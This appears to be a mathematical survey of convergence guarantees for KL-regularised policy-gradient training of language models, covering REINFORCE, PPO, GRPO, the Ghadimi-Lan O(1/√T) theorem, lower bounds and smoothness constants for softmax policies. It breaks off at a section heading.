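# Convergence rates for stochastic policy gradient with a KL penalty in language-model reinforcement learning

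## The objective, its gradient and what convergence can mean

Given a prompt, a language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Developers first train the model to imitate existing text, and many then train it further by reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates responses, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. The scoring rule may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a program that checks a mathematical answer.

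In most language-model reinforcement learning, the optimiser uses a batch of sampled responses to estimate the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the average reward rises fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. The method is called stochastic because the finite batch makes the estimate noisy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here is the language model itself. A convergence rate is a bound on how far such a procedure can still be from its goal after T steps. For language models, there is more than one reasonable way to define the goal, and a rate for one definition may not give a rate for the others.

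### The penalised objective

Write x for a prompt, y for a complete response, r(x,y) for its reward and π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to y. The objective is

J_β(θ) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over training prompts and over responses sampled from π_θ. The reference model π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same prompts and responses, and β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the reference.

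The formula treats a whole response as one action that receives one reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) also describes the problem token by token, where the state is the prompt plus the response so far and the action is the next token. The two descriptions agree if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Implementations often use the token-level description. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward comes at the end of the response and each token carries a share of the penalty.

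In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took the KL penalty from earlier work on sequence generation and applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used it mainly because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy in that range. The penalty also keeps outputs varied. In their style tasks, the human judges rated only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

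*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that, even with a perfect reward, the policy that maximises expected reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. This is undesirable when the task is to write a poem or hold a conversation.

The case for the penalty is weaker where a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in domains such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training an open model without the penalty, which it calls common practice, and reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. Theorems that require β > 0 therefore apply to only some of the training that laboratories run.

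The effect of a KL penalty depends on the order of its arguments. The usual penalty, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), is the reverse KL. It averages over responses from the model being trained, so it can be estimated from the samples already drawn for training. It becomes infinite if π_θ gives any probability to a response that π_ref cannot produce. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), averages over the reference model's responses and grows large when π_θ has nearly stopped producing a response that the reference produces often. Minimising the reverse KL pulls a policy towards the reference's most probable responses, while minimising the forward KL makes it cover all of the reference's responses. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the forward KL on correct responses only, comparing the two models after discarding every response that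 a checker rejects.

### The gradient

Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is then the sum over y of π_θ(y)·[r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))]. The parameters appear twice, once in the weight π_θ(y) and once inside the logarithm, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J_β = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y)·[r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))] − β Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

The second sum vanishes. Since π_θ ∇log π_θ = ∇π_θ, it equals the gradient of Σ_y π_θ(y), and probabilities sum to 1 whatever θ is. Applying the same substitution to the first sum turns it into an expectation:

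∇J_β(θ) = E[∇log π_θ(y|x) · (r(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))]

So the optimiser can treat the penalty as a fixed deduction from the reward, even though it depends on θ. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for the gradient of an average when the function being averaged also depends on the parameters. The second sum above is the extra term in that rule. It is zero only on average, and only over responses drawn from π_θ. Some training code violates that condition, which biases its gradient.

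In *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, a set of university lecture slides, Jamieson uses the same cancellation to prove that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A baseline is any number that does not depend on the response, and a good one, such as the average reward for the prompt, greatly reduces the noise.

### REINFORCE, PPO-Clip and GRPO

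REINFORCE (1992) applies the formula directly. The optimiser samples responses from the current model, multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by its reward (less the penalty, if there is one), averages the results, takes one step and discards the batch. The estimate is unbiased but has high variance. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect and no penalty or baseline, a batch with no correct responses gives a gradient of exactly zero.

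Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so PPO-Clip takes several gradient steps on each batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines its objective as the mean of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−c, 1+c)·A). Here ρ is the ratio of an action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and the advantage A estimates how much better the action is than the average one. Once ρ rises above 1+c for a good action, or falls below 1−c for a bad one, that term stops contributing to the gradient. Changes in ρ that make the objective worse are not clipped. Of the three clipping ranges tested on seven simulated robot tasks, c = 0.2 scored best. The paper also tests a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, but that penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the batch. Language-model training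 adds a separate penalty for distance from a fixed reference policy, and PPO implementations usually subtract this penalty from the reward at each token.

PPO needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate advantages. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does not. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that response. It keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. The original run used 64 responses per question, β = 0.04 and a single update per batch, so the two policies in the ratio were identical and the clipping had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a practical reason for moving the penalty: when PPO subtracts it at every token, the deductions add up and may discourage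 long answers.

### The optimal policy

If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one has a closed form. For a fixed prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this expression for the reward into J_β, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

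J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments coincide. Hence π* is the unique maximiser, the maximum is β log Z, and for every policy π

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

With many prompts, the identity holds for each prompt and therefore for the average. The divergence on the right measures distance to the optimum, unlike the penalty, which measures distance to the reference. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula's form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s.

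The formula reweights the reference model's probabilities, so two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and a response with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero however high its reward. When rewards are only 0 or 1, π* approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct as β shrinks to zero. Plain reward maximisation does not favour this distribution, since every distribution over correct responses earns the same expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the forward KL between π* and this limiting distribution goes to zero, but the reverse KL is infinite for every β > 0 because π* always leaves some probability on wrong responses.

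Suppose there are just two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The optimal policy gives the good response probability 0.1·exp(1/β) / (0.1·exp(1/β) + 0.9), which is also the policy's expected reward.

| β | Good response under π* | KL(π*‖π_ref) | Maximum of J_β | J_β at the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
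| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.159 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.247 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.1 |

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy still gives the bad response more than half the time, so more training on that objective cannot fix this.

### Concave in the probabilities, not in the parameters

J_β is easy to maximise as a function of the probabilities because it is strongly concave in them. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, and the penalty contributes a second derivative of −β/π(y) for each response, which is at most −β because no probability exceeds 1. J_β therefore has a single peak and falls below its maximum by at least an amount proportional to the squared distance from that peak. Combining the KL identity with Pinsker's inequality gives J_β(π*) − J_β(π) ≥ (β/2)·d², where d is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities under π* and π.

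An optimiser updates θ, however, and the mapping from θ to probabilities can make the objective non-concave in θ. Jamieson gives a small example without a penalty. Two choices must both be right to earn the reward, and each has its own softmax parameters. One setting makes each choice right with probability 3/4, for an expected reward of 9/16. The mirror-image setting has probability 1/4 and expected reward 1/16. Halfway between them in parameter space, both probabilities are 1/2 and the expected reward is 1/4. This is below 5/16, the average of the endpoints, so the expected reward is not concave in θ.

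Adding the penalty does not repair this. Return to the two responses, write p for the probability of the good one, and let θ be its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). At β = 0.1 the objective levels off near −0.01 as θ goes to minus infinity and near 0.77 as θ goes to plus infinity. A concave function on the whole line, unless it is constant, must fall without limit in at least one direction, and this one never does. Its derivative is

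dJ_β/dθ = p(1−p)·(1 − β(θ − θ_ref))

with θ_ref = log(1/9), the log-odds under the reference model. The second factor is zero only at the optimum, but the first shrinks towards zero whenever the policy becomes nearly certain of either response, including the bad one. At p = 0.001 the derivative is about 0.0015, some sixty times smaller than at the reference model, while J_β is −0.009 against a maximum of 0.770.

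### Three things "converges" can mean

A convergence theorem may guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. General results on noisy gradient ascent do this by bounding the smallest expected squared gradient norm over T updates at order 1/√T, without requiring concavity. But the policy with p = 0.001 would also meet this criterion unless the threshold for a small gradient were strict. Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can spend a very long time near such policies, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty.

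A stronger theorem bounds the gap in the regularised value, J_β(π*) − J_β(π_θ) ≤ ε. By the KL identity, this is equivalent to KL(π_θ‖π*) ≤ ε/β, so a given ε constrains the policy less when β is small. For ε = 0.01, the divergence can be as large as 0.02 at β = 0.5 and 0.1 at β = 0.1. The network may not be able to represent π* exactly for any θ, and if it can't, further training cannot reduce the gap below some minimum.

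Users of a model mostly care about the third quantity, the gap between the expected reward and the highest reward available. A policy can maximise the regularised value and still leave a large gap. At β = 0.5 in the example, π* has an expected reward of 0.45 out of a possible 1. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) likewise notes that, under a strong penalty, algorithms that learn by trial and error may perform excellently on the regularised objective without being optimal on plain reward.

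A bound on the gap in J_β also gives a bound on the gap in expected reward. Let q be the probability that the reference model gives to the best responses for a prompt. The reference model restricted to those responses has the maximum reward and a divergence of log(1/q) from π_ref, so the maximum of J_β is at least the maximum reward minus β log(1/q). Since the penalty can only lower the objective, a policy within ε of the maximum of J_β has an expected reward within ε + β log(1/q) of the best possible. This bound can be very loose. At β = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the bound on the optimal policy's shortfall is 0.23, while the true shortfall is 0.0004.

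This argument guarantees an expected reward within 2ε of the best only if β is at most ε/log(1/q), which is about 0.004 for ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1. A convergence rate for the regularised value therefore gives a rate for reward only if β shrinks with ε, and any constant in the theorem that grows as β falls then worsens the final bound.

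## The O(1/√T) theorem for stochastic gradient ascent

Proving that the gradient of J_β becomes small takes much less knowledge of the objective's shape than proving that J_β gets close to its maximum, which requires detailed knowledge. Ghadimi and Lan (2013) gave the standard proof for the gradient in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. It covers any smooth objective and any unbiased gradient estimate with bounded variance. The usual convergence rate for REINFORCE follows from their theorem. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) points out that this rate does not come directly from the 1992 paper that introduced REINFORCE.

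### Statement and proof

Let J be the function to maximise. Training starts at parameters θ_1 and repeats the update θ_{t+1} = θ_t + αg_t, where g_t is the gradient estimate at step t. The theorem assumes that:

- J has a finite upper bound J*, so the initial gap Δ = J* − J(θ_1) is finite;
- J is L-smooth, meaning ‖∇J(θ) − ∇J(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′;
- given everything before step t, g_t has mean ∇J(θ_t) and expected squared error at most σ².

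If the rewards have an upper bound, so does J_β, because the KL penalty can only lower J_β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training starts at the reference model, Δ is at most 1. Smoothness and bounded variance depend on how the policy is parameterized, and a biased gradient estimate violates the condition on the mean. The theorem still holds if the noise depends on the current parameters. Ghadimi and Lan explicitly include objectives in which the data distribution changes with the parameters, as it does when a model trains on its own responses.

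The proof starts from a consequence of smoothness. An L-smooth function cannot bend downwards faster than a parabola with curvature L, so

J(θ_{t+1}) ≥ J(θ_t) + α⟨∇J(θ_t), g_t⟩ − (Lα²/2)‖g_t‖²

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Now average over the noise at step t. The inner product becomes ‖∇J(θ_t)‖², and ‖g_t‖² becomes at most ‖∇J(θ_t)‖² + σ². The gradient terms together have the coefficient α(1 − Lα/2), which is at least α/2 if α ≤ 1/L. Rearranging gives

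(α/2)‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ E[J(θ_{t+1})] − J(θ_t) + Lα²σ²/2

When the gradient is large, J therefore rises on average, apart from a loss due to noise. The rise is proportional to α and the loss to α², so J still rises on average with noisy gradients if the steps are small enough.

Next, take expectations over the whole run and add up the inequalities for all T steps. The intermediate values of J cancel, leaving only the total rise from start to finish, which cannot exceed Δ. Dividing by αT/2 gives

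(1/T) Σ_t E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(αT) + Lασ²

A larger learning rate shrinks the term that contains Δ and increases the noise term. They are equal at α = √(2Δ/(Lσ²T)). Taking α to be the smaller of this value and 1/L gives the theorem in its usual form:

(1/T) Σ_t E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2LΔ/T + 2σ√(2LΔ/T)

When the gradients are exact, σ is zero and the bound reduces to 2LΔ/T. Noisy gradients add the square-root term, which dominates for large T and makes the bound O(1/√T).

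Nobody knows L, Δ or σ for a large language model, but moderate errors in the learning rate don't loosen the bound much. If α is c times its best value and still below 1/L, the bound grows by a factor of about (c + 1/c)/2, so a learning rate ten times too small makes it about five times larger. Ghadimi and Lan also show that overestimating L by a factor of up to √T preserves the O(1/√T) rate. The best learning rate shrinks as the planned run gets longer, so if α stays fixed while T grows, the bound levels off at Lασ² instead of falling to zero.

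### What the rate measures

The bound is on the squared gradient norm. The norm itself falls only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. Suppose L, Δ and σ all equal 1:

| Steps T | Learning rate α | Bound on average squared norm | Bound on average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0090 | 0.095 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00045 | 0.00089 | 0.030 |

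Reaching a gradient norm of 0.30 takes 1,000 steps with stochastic gradients, and reaching 0.030 takes about 10 million. With exact gradients, the same norms would take 22 and about 2,200 steps.

Reaching a gradient norm of ε takes about 8LΔσ²/ε⁴ steps when noise dominates. Ghadimi and Lan report the complexity as 1/ε² because their ε is the target for the squared norm. Most later papers use ε for the norm itself and write the same result as 1/ε⁴.

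A well-known O(1/√T) bound on the value gap, J* − J, is easy to confuse with this one, but it requires J to be concave in the parameters. Ghadimi and Lan prove a version of it for the same algorithm. The expected gap is at most LD²/T + 2Dσ/√T, where D is the distance from θ_1 to a maximiser. With L, D and σ equal to 1, 1,000 steps bring the expected value within 0.064 of the maximum, and reducing the gap to a tenth of that takes about 100 times as many steps. This stronger bound does not apply to J_β, because J_β is not concave in the parameters of a softmax policy.

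A small value gap always implies a small gradient. An exact gradient step with step size 1/L raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L), and this increase cannot exceed the gap J* − J, so ‖∇J‖² ≤ 2L(J* − J). The converse can fail badly. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the derivative is only 0.0015 at p = 0.001, where the policy almost never gives the good response. In this example, L is about 0.08, Δ is 0.67, and σ² is about 0.09 for REINFORCE with one response per update. After 1,000 updates, the theorem guarantees only that the root-mean-square derivative is at most 0.08, compared with a derivative of 0.09 at the reference model before training. Guaranteeing a derivative below 0.0015 would take about 8 billion updates.

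### The average iterate and the last one

The theorem bounds the average squared gradient norm over the whole run, but a developer needs a single model. Ghadimi and Lan get one by stopping training at a random step. With a constant learning rate, every step is equally likely, so the expected squared gradient norm of the resulting model equals the average in the theorem. The model with the smallest gradient norm would also satisfy the bound, but finding it would take extra samples because only noisy gradients are available.

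Even then, the guarantee is an average over possible runs. By Markov's inequality, a single run has at most a 10% chance of exceeding ten times the bound on the squared gradient norm. In the example with T = 1,000, the norm is therefore below 0.96 with at least 90% probability, while no point with a gap of 1 or less can have a norm above 1.41. Ghadimi and Lan improve on this by running the algorithm several times independently and keeping the output with the smallest estimated gradient. If Λ is the allowed probability of failure, the leading term in the number of stochastic gradients needed then grows as log(1/Λ) instead of 1/Λ². For a language model, this requires several training runs.

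The last iterate, which is often the model that developers keep, has no comparable guarantee. Drori and Shamir (2021), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that no such guarantee is possible under these assumptions alone, unless the bound depends on the number of parameters. Their example is an S-shaped curve that is flat at height −1/2 on the left and at height 1/2 on the right, with slope 1 in the middle. A run that starts far out on either flat part never moves. The final position changes continuously with the starting position, so for every T some start between these extremes puts the last iterate exactly in the middle, where the slope is 1.

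To extend the argument to noisy gradients, Drori and Shamir place the curve along one direction of a very high-dimensional space. The total variance is at most σ², so some direction has almost no noise, and the noiseless argument nearly applies there. The last gradient then has a norm of at least 1/2 with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The result also covers any fixed weighted average of the parameters, but not a randomly chosen step, which is unlikely to be the one that lands on the steep part. The bad starting point depends on T, so the theorem does not imply that the last iterate of a typical run is bad.

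Concavity removes this obstacle. *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* (Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues, 2025) shows that the last iterate's expected value gap is then of order ln(T)/√T, almost the same as for an average of the iterates. The proof requires every sampled function to be concave (convex, in the paper's minimisation setting), but does not need a uniform bound on the variance. Guarantees that hold with probability 1 along a single run are weaker. *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (2026) finds that, for smooth problems of this type, the worst-case exponent of T is −1/3 instead of −1/2.

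### Larger batches

If each update averages the gradient over m independent responses, the variance falls from σ² to σ²/m. The bound before choosing α becomes 2Δ/(αT) + Lασ²/m. Let N = mT be the total number of responses. As long as the best learning rate stays below 1/L, the tuned bound is 2σ√(2LΔ/N), which depends on N but not on how the responses are divided into batches. For L = Δ = σ = 1 and a million responses:

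| Batch size m | Updates T | Learning rate α | Bound on average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| 707 | 1,414 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.142 |

Larger batches therefore replace many small steps with fewer large ones, without requiring more samples, until the learning rate reaches 1/L. Beyond that, the steps cannot grow and the extra averaging is mostly wasted. The learning rate reaches this limit at a batch size of m = σ√(N/(2LΔ)), so the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the sample budget. *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization* (Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang, 2013) recommends the same square-root growth for a more general problem with constraints.

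Language-model training shows a similar pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. They plotted accuracy on competition problems against the number of responses used. Batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts followed nearly the same curve, but batches of 2,048 and 4,096 did not. The learning rate had to increase with the batch size. Doubling the batch without changing the learning rate increased the number of responses needed to reach the target accuracy by 67%.

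Li and colleagues increased the learning rate with the square root of the batch size m, whereas under the theorem, for a fixed number of responses, the increase should be proportional to m. The difference arises because they used Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. When noise dominates, that size falls as m^(−1/2), so dividing by it supplies the missing factor of √m.

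The same experiments show that the logged gradient norm is a poor check on the theorem. For batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, the logged norm fell with batch size at a fitted exponent of −0.468, close to the −0.5 expected of pure noise. In this range, the logged norm therefore mostly measures sampling error and may fall only because the batch is larger, whereas the theorem bounds the norm of the true gradient.

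### Why no general method does better

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) prove in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that the ε^(−4) rate is the best possible under the theorem's assumptions. For every algorithm that learns about the objective through noisy gradients, there is an L-smooth function on which it needs at least a constant times LΔσ²/ε⁴ gradient queries. This holds even if the algorithm also receives exact function values.

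Their hard function links about LΔ/ε² coordinates in a chain. An algorithm must move along every coordinate to reach a small gradient, and the gradient at any point reveals only the next one. Because of the noise, each query reveals that coordinate with a probability of only about ε²/σ², so finding it takes about σ²/ε² queries. Multiplying by the length of the chain gives a total that scales as ε^(−4). In concave problems, the number of queries needed to optimise and the number needed to estimate the gradient are added instead of multiplied, and the best algorithms need only about ε^(−2) queries.

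Plain stochastic gradient ascent does not get this improvement. Drori and Shamir show that with standard learning-rate schedules it needs about ε^(−4) steps before any iterate has a gradient norm below ε, even on concave quadratic functions with Gaussian noise. Reducing this to ε^(−2) steps takes a more complicated algorithm.

The lower bound of Arjevani and colleagues matches the upper bound in its dependence on ε, L, Δ and σ, but not in its constant. Their proof gives a constant of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for algorithms, such as plain gradient ascent, that move only along coordinates in which they have already seen a non-zero gradient, while the constant in the upper bound is 8. The two bounds therefore establish the rate, but give little idea of how many steps a particular ε requires.

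Drori and Shamir prove a lower bound that is much closer to the upper bound, but it applies only to stochastic gradient ascent. They build an objective with a constant slope in one direction and add a new coordinate for each step. At each step, the noise moves the parameters along the new coordinate to a point where the objective is lower but flat in that coordinate. This drop offsets some or all of the gain from climbing the slope, and the gradient never changes. For L = Δ = σ = 1 and 1,000 iterates, every iterate has a gradient norm of 0.125, while the upper bound is 0.30. With a slightly sharper upper bound, the two bounds on the squared norm differ by a factor of at most about 2√2 in long runs.

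These lower bounds concern the worst function in a very large class. An algorithm designed knowing only L, Δ and σ cannot guarantee a better rate. But J_β for a given model and reward is one particular function, and the proofs give no reason to think it resembles the hard ones. The hard functions need more dimensions as ε shrinks, and Arjevani and colleagues place all the noise on the one coordinate that the algorithm needs next.

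In reinforcement learning, the optimiser also has more information than a gradient. It has the prompts, responses and rewards, and can compute the probability of each response under other parameters. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) extends the lower bound to a form of policy optimisation, but only by hiding states and actions from the learner and letting the rewards depend on the policy's parameters. The paper states that the bound does not apply directly to ordinary reinforcement learning.

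### Structure that allows a faster rate

If a sample's gradient changes little when the parameters change little, the optimiser can compute the same sample's gradient at the old and new parameters and use the difference to update its previous gradient estimate. This technique, called variance reduction, lowers the number of samples needed to reach a gradient of size ε to ε^(−3), which Arjevani and colleagues prove is the best possible under this assumption.

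Reusing a response generated by an older policy requires an importance weight, the ratio of the response's probabilities under the new and old policies. Paczolay and colleagues show that the variance of these weights can be infinite, for example when the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy grows by a factor of √2. Earlier analyses assumed the variance was bounded. Paczolay and colleagues instead use defensive importance sampling, which draws samples from a mixture of the two policies to keep the weights bounded, and still reach the ε^(−3) rate.

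Convergence can be faster still when the gradient noise vanishes at the optimum. For smooth concave problems of this kind, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) shows that the last iterate's expected value gap falls at about 1/T with a constant learning rate. The KL-regularised objective has such an optimum if the network can represent π*. At π*, the penalised reward r − β log(π*/π_ref) equals β log Z for every response to a prompt, so subtracting β log Z as a baseline makes every sampled gradient exactly zero. This suggests but does not guarantee faster convergence near the optimum, because the 1/T proof requires concavity, which J_β lacks.

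Neither variance reduction nor vanishing noise turns a small gradient into a small value gap when the objective is not concave. For that, Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, assume weak gradient domination, a form of Łojasiewicz inequality:

J* − J(θ) ≤ χ‖∇J(θ)‖ + ψ

Here χ and ψ are constants, and the same values must work for every θ the algorithm may visit. If ψ is zero, every stationary point is optimal. The theorem's T^(−1/4) bound on the gradient norm implies a value gap of at most ψ + ε after about ε^(−4) samples. More careful analyses of ordinary policy gradient reduce this to about ε^(−3) samples. Cesani and colleagues reach about ε^(−2) for the last iterate by combining variance reduction with defensive importance sampling, and prove a lower bound of the same order.

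They study expected reward without a KL penalty and assume that the objective satisfies the inequality. For J_β, the inequality can fail over the full parameter space. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, as the good response's probability goes to zero, the derivative also goes to zero, but the value gap approaches 0.78. No finite χ can make up for the vanishing derivative, so ψ would have to be at least 0.78, which is more than the gap at the start of training.

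## Softmax policies in a table: where the assumptions can be proved

The O(1/√T) theorem assumes a smoothness constant L and a variance bound σ² but doesn't give values for them. Short calculations give both for a tabular softmax policy, which has one free parameter, called a logit, for every action in every state. The probability of an action in a given state is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for all actions in that state.

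A language model's table can treat either whole responses or single tokens as actions. If the actions are whole responses, the table has a row for each prompt and a column for each possible response. If they are tokens, it has a row for each combination of prompt and partial response, and a column for each token in the vocabulary. No computer could hold either table, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁷⁶ responses of 1,000 tokens. But the calculations show how the constants depend on β, response length and vocabulary size, and they lead to an inequality guaranteeing that a small gradient implies a small value gap.

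### Bounded variance with an unbounded penalty

The REINFORCE estimate can be unbounded even when the rewards are bounded, because it uses the penalised reward r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)). As π_θ(y) approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the penalised reward grows without limit. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the penalised reward of the good response is 2.15 when its probability is 10⁻⁶, and 23.8 when its probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

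The variance stays finite because the policy rarely samples the responses for which log π_θ is extreme. A response with probability p contributes p(log p)² to the mean square of log π_θ. This product is at most about 0.54 and goes to zero as p does.

The calculation is simplest when the reference is uniform. The reverse KL is then log|A| minus the entropy of the policy, where |A| is the number of actions, so the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy. This is entropy regularisation, a much older technique. The constant log|A| acts as a baseline and can be dropped. With three or more actions, the mean of (log π_θ)² is largest for the uniform policy, where it equals (log|A|)². The gradient of log π_θ with respect to the logits has a squared norm of at most 2. With rewards between 0 and r_max, the variance of the REINFORCE estimate is therefore at most

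4(r_max² + β²(log|A|)²)

For tasks with many steps, theorists usually weight a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so roughly 1/(1−γ) steps matter. A similar proof for an estimator that stops at a random step gives the bound 8(r_max² + β²(log|A|)²)/((1−γ)²(1−√γ)²).

The single-step argument extends to any reference model that gives every action a positive probability. Since log π_θ and log π_ref are never positive, the square of their difference is at most the sum of their squares. This adds β²‖log π_ref‖∞² inside the brackets, where ‖log π_ref‖∞ is the logarithm of one over the smallest reference probability.

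When whole responses are actions, 1,000-token responses and a vocabulary of 150,000 give log|A| = 11,918. ‖log π_ref‖∞ is at least as large, because the smallest probability cannot exceed the average one. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.01, the variance bound is then at least 114,000, compared with 2 for the reward alone. The bound is so large because it covers policies that often give responses the reference model almost never gives. When the policy equals the reference model, the log-ratio is zero and the penalty adds no noise.

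### The smoothness constant

For the reverse KL penalty and any reference model with positive probabilities, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip*, give the smoothness constant

L = 8r_max/(1−γ)³ + β(2 log|A| + 4‖log π_ref‖∞ + 2)/(1−γ)²

The first term comes from the reward and the second from the penalty. Setting γ = 0 gives the case in which a whole response is one action. With tokens as actions, 1/(1−γ) = 1,000 matches the length of the response. The other values are the same as before:

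| Action | log of number of actions | Reward term | KL term | L, at least | Largest learning rate, 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 11,918 | 8 | 715 | 723 | 0.0014 |
| Token | 11.9 | 8 billion | 735,000 | 8 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These are minimum values because a real reference model is far from uniform. If its least likely token always had probability e⁻³⁰, the constant for whole responses would be about 1,450.

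The steps in the published proof lead to a slightly larger constant than the published formula gives, about 1,080 for whole responses and 9 billion for tokens, but the difference hardly matters here. For whole responses, calculating the second derivative directly confirms that the published formula is a valid bound.

A learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ would make training too slow to be practical. If the total reward of a response is at most 1, the reward's derivative with respect to any one logit is at most 1/4. Without the penalty, changing a logit by 1 would then take more than 30 billion updates. These learning rates apply to logits in a table, so they are not directly comparable with the rates developers use for network weights.

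The figure of 8 billion comes more from the formula's generality than from the shape of the language-model objective. The formula allows a reward of up to r_max at every step and allows states to repeat. In text generation, the reward usually comes only at the end, and a given partial response occurs at most once.

Those two facts give a much smaller constant for the reward. When the logits move in a direction v of length 1, the log-probability of the sampled response changes at a rate s. The second derivative of the expected reward along v is E[r·s²] − E[r·V], where V is the sum, over the tokens of the response, of the variance of v's entries under the policy's next-token probabilities. The contributions of different tokens to s are uncorrelated, so E[s²] = E[V]. Since no row of the table counts more than once per response, E[V] is at most 1/2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the second derivative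 therefore lies between −1/2 and 1/2 for any response length and vocabulary size.

The KL term's contribution to L is harder to reduce. Suppose the policy gives 21% probability to the response that the reference model considers least likely, and divides the rest in proportion to the reference probabilities. The second derivative of the KL divergence with respect to that response's logit is then about 0.096·‖log π_ref‖∞. With β = 0.01 and whole responses as actions, this contributes at least 11 to L, so the smallest valid L lies between about 11 and the published bound. But near the reference model, the curvature of J_β is only about 1/2, so the global constant requires small steps because of policies that may never occur during the run.

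The published L and the variance bound make the O(1/√T) theorem very weak for whole responses. With L = 723, σ² = 114,000 and an initial gap of 1, the theorem guarantees a gradient norm of 0.1 only after about 6.6 trillion updates with one response each.

### From a small gradient to a small gap

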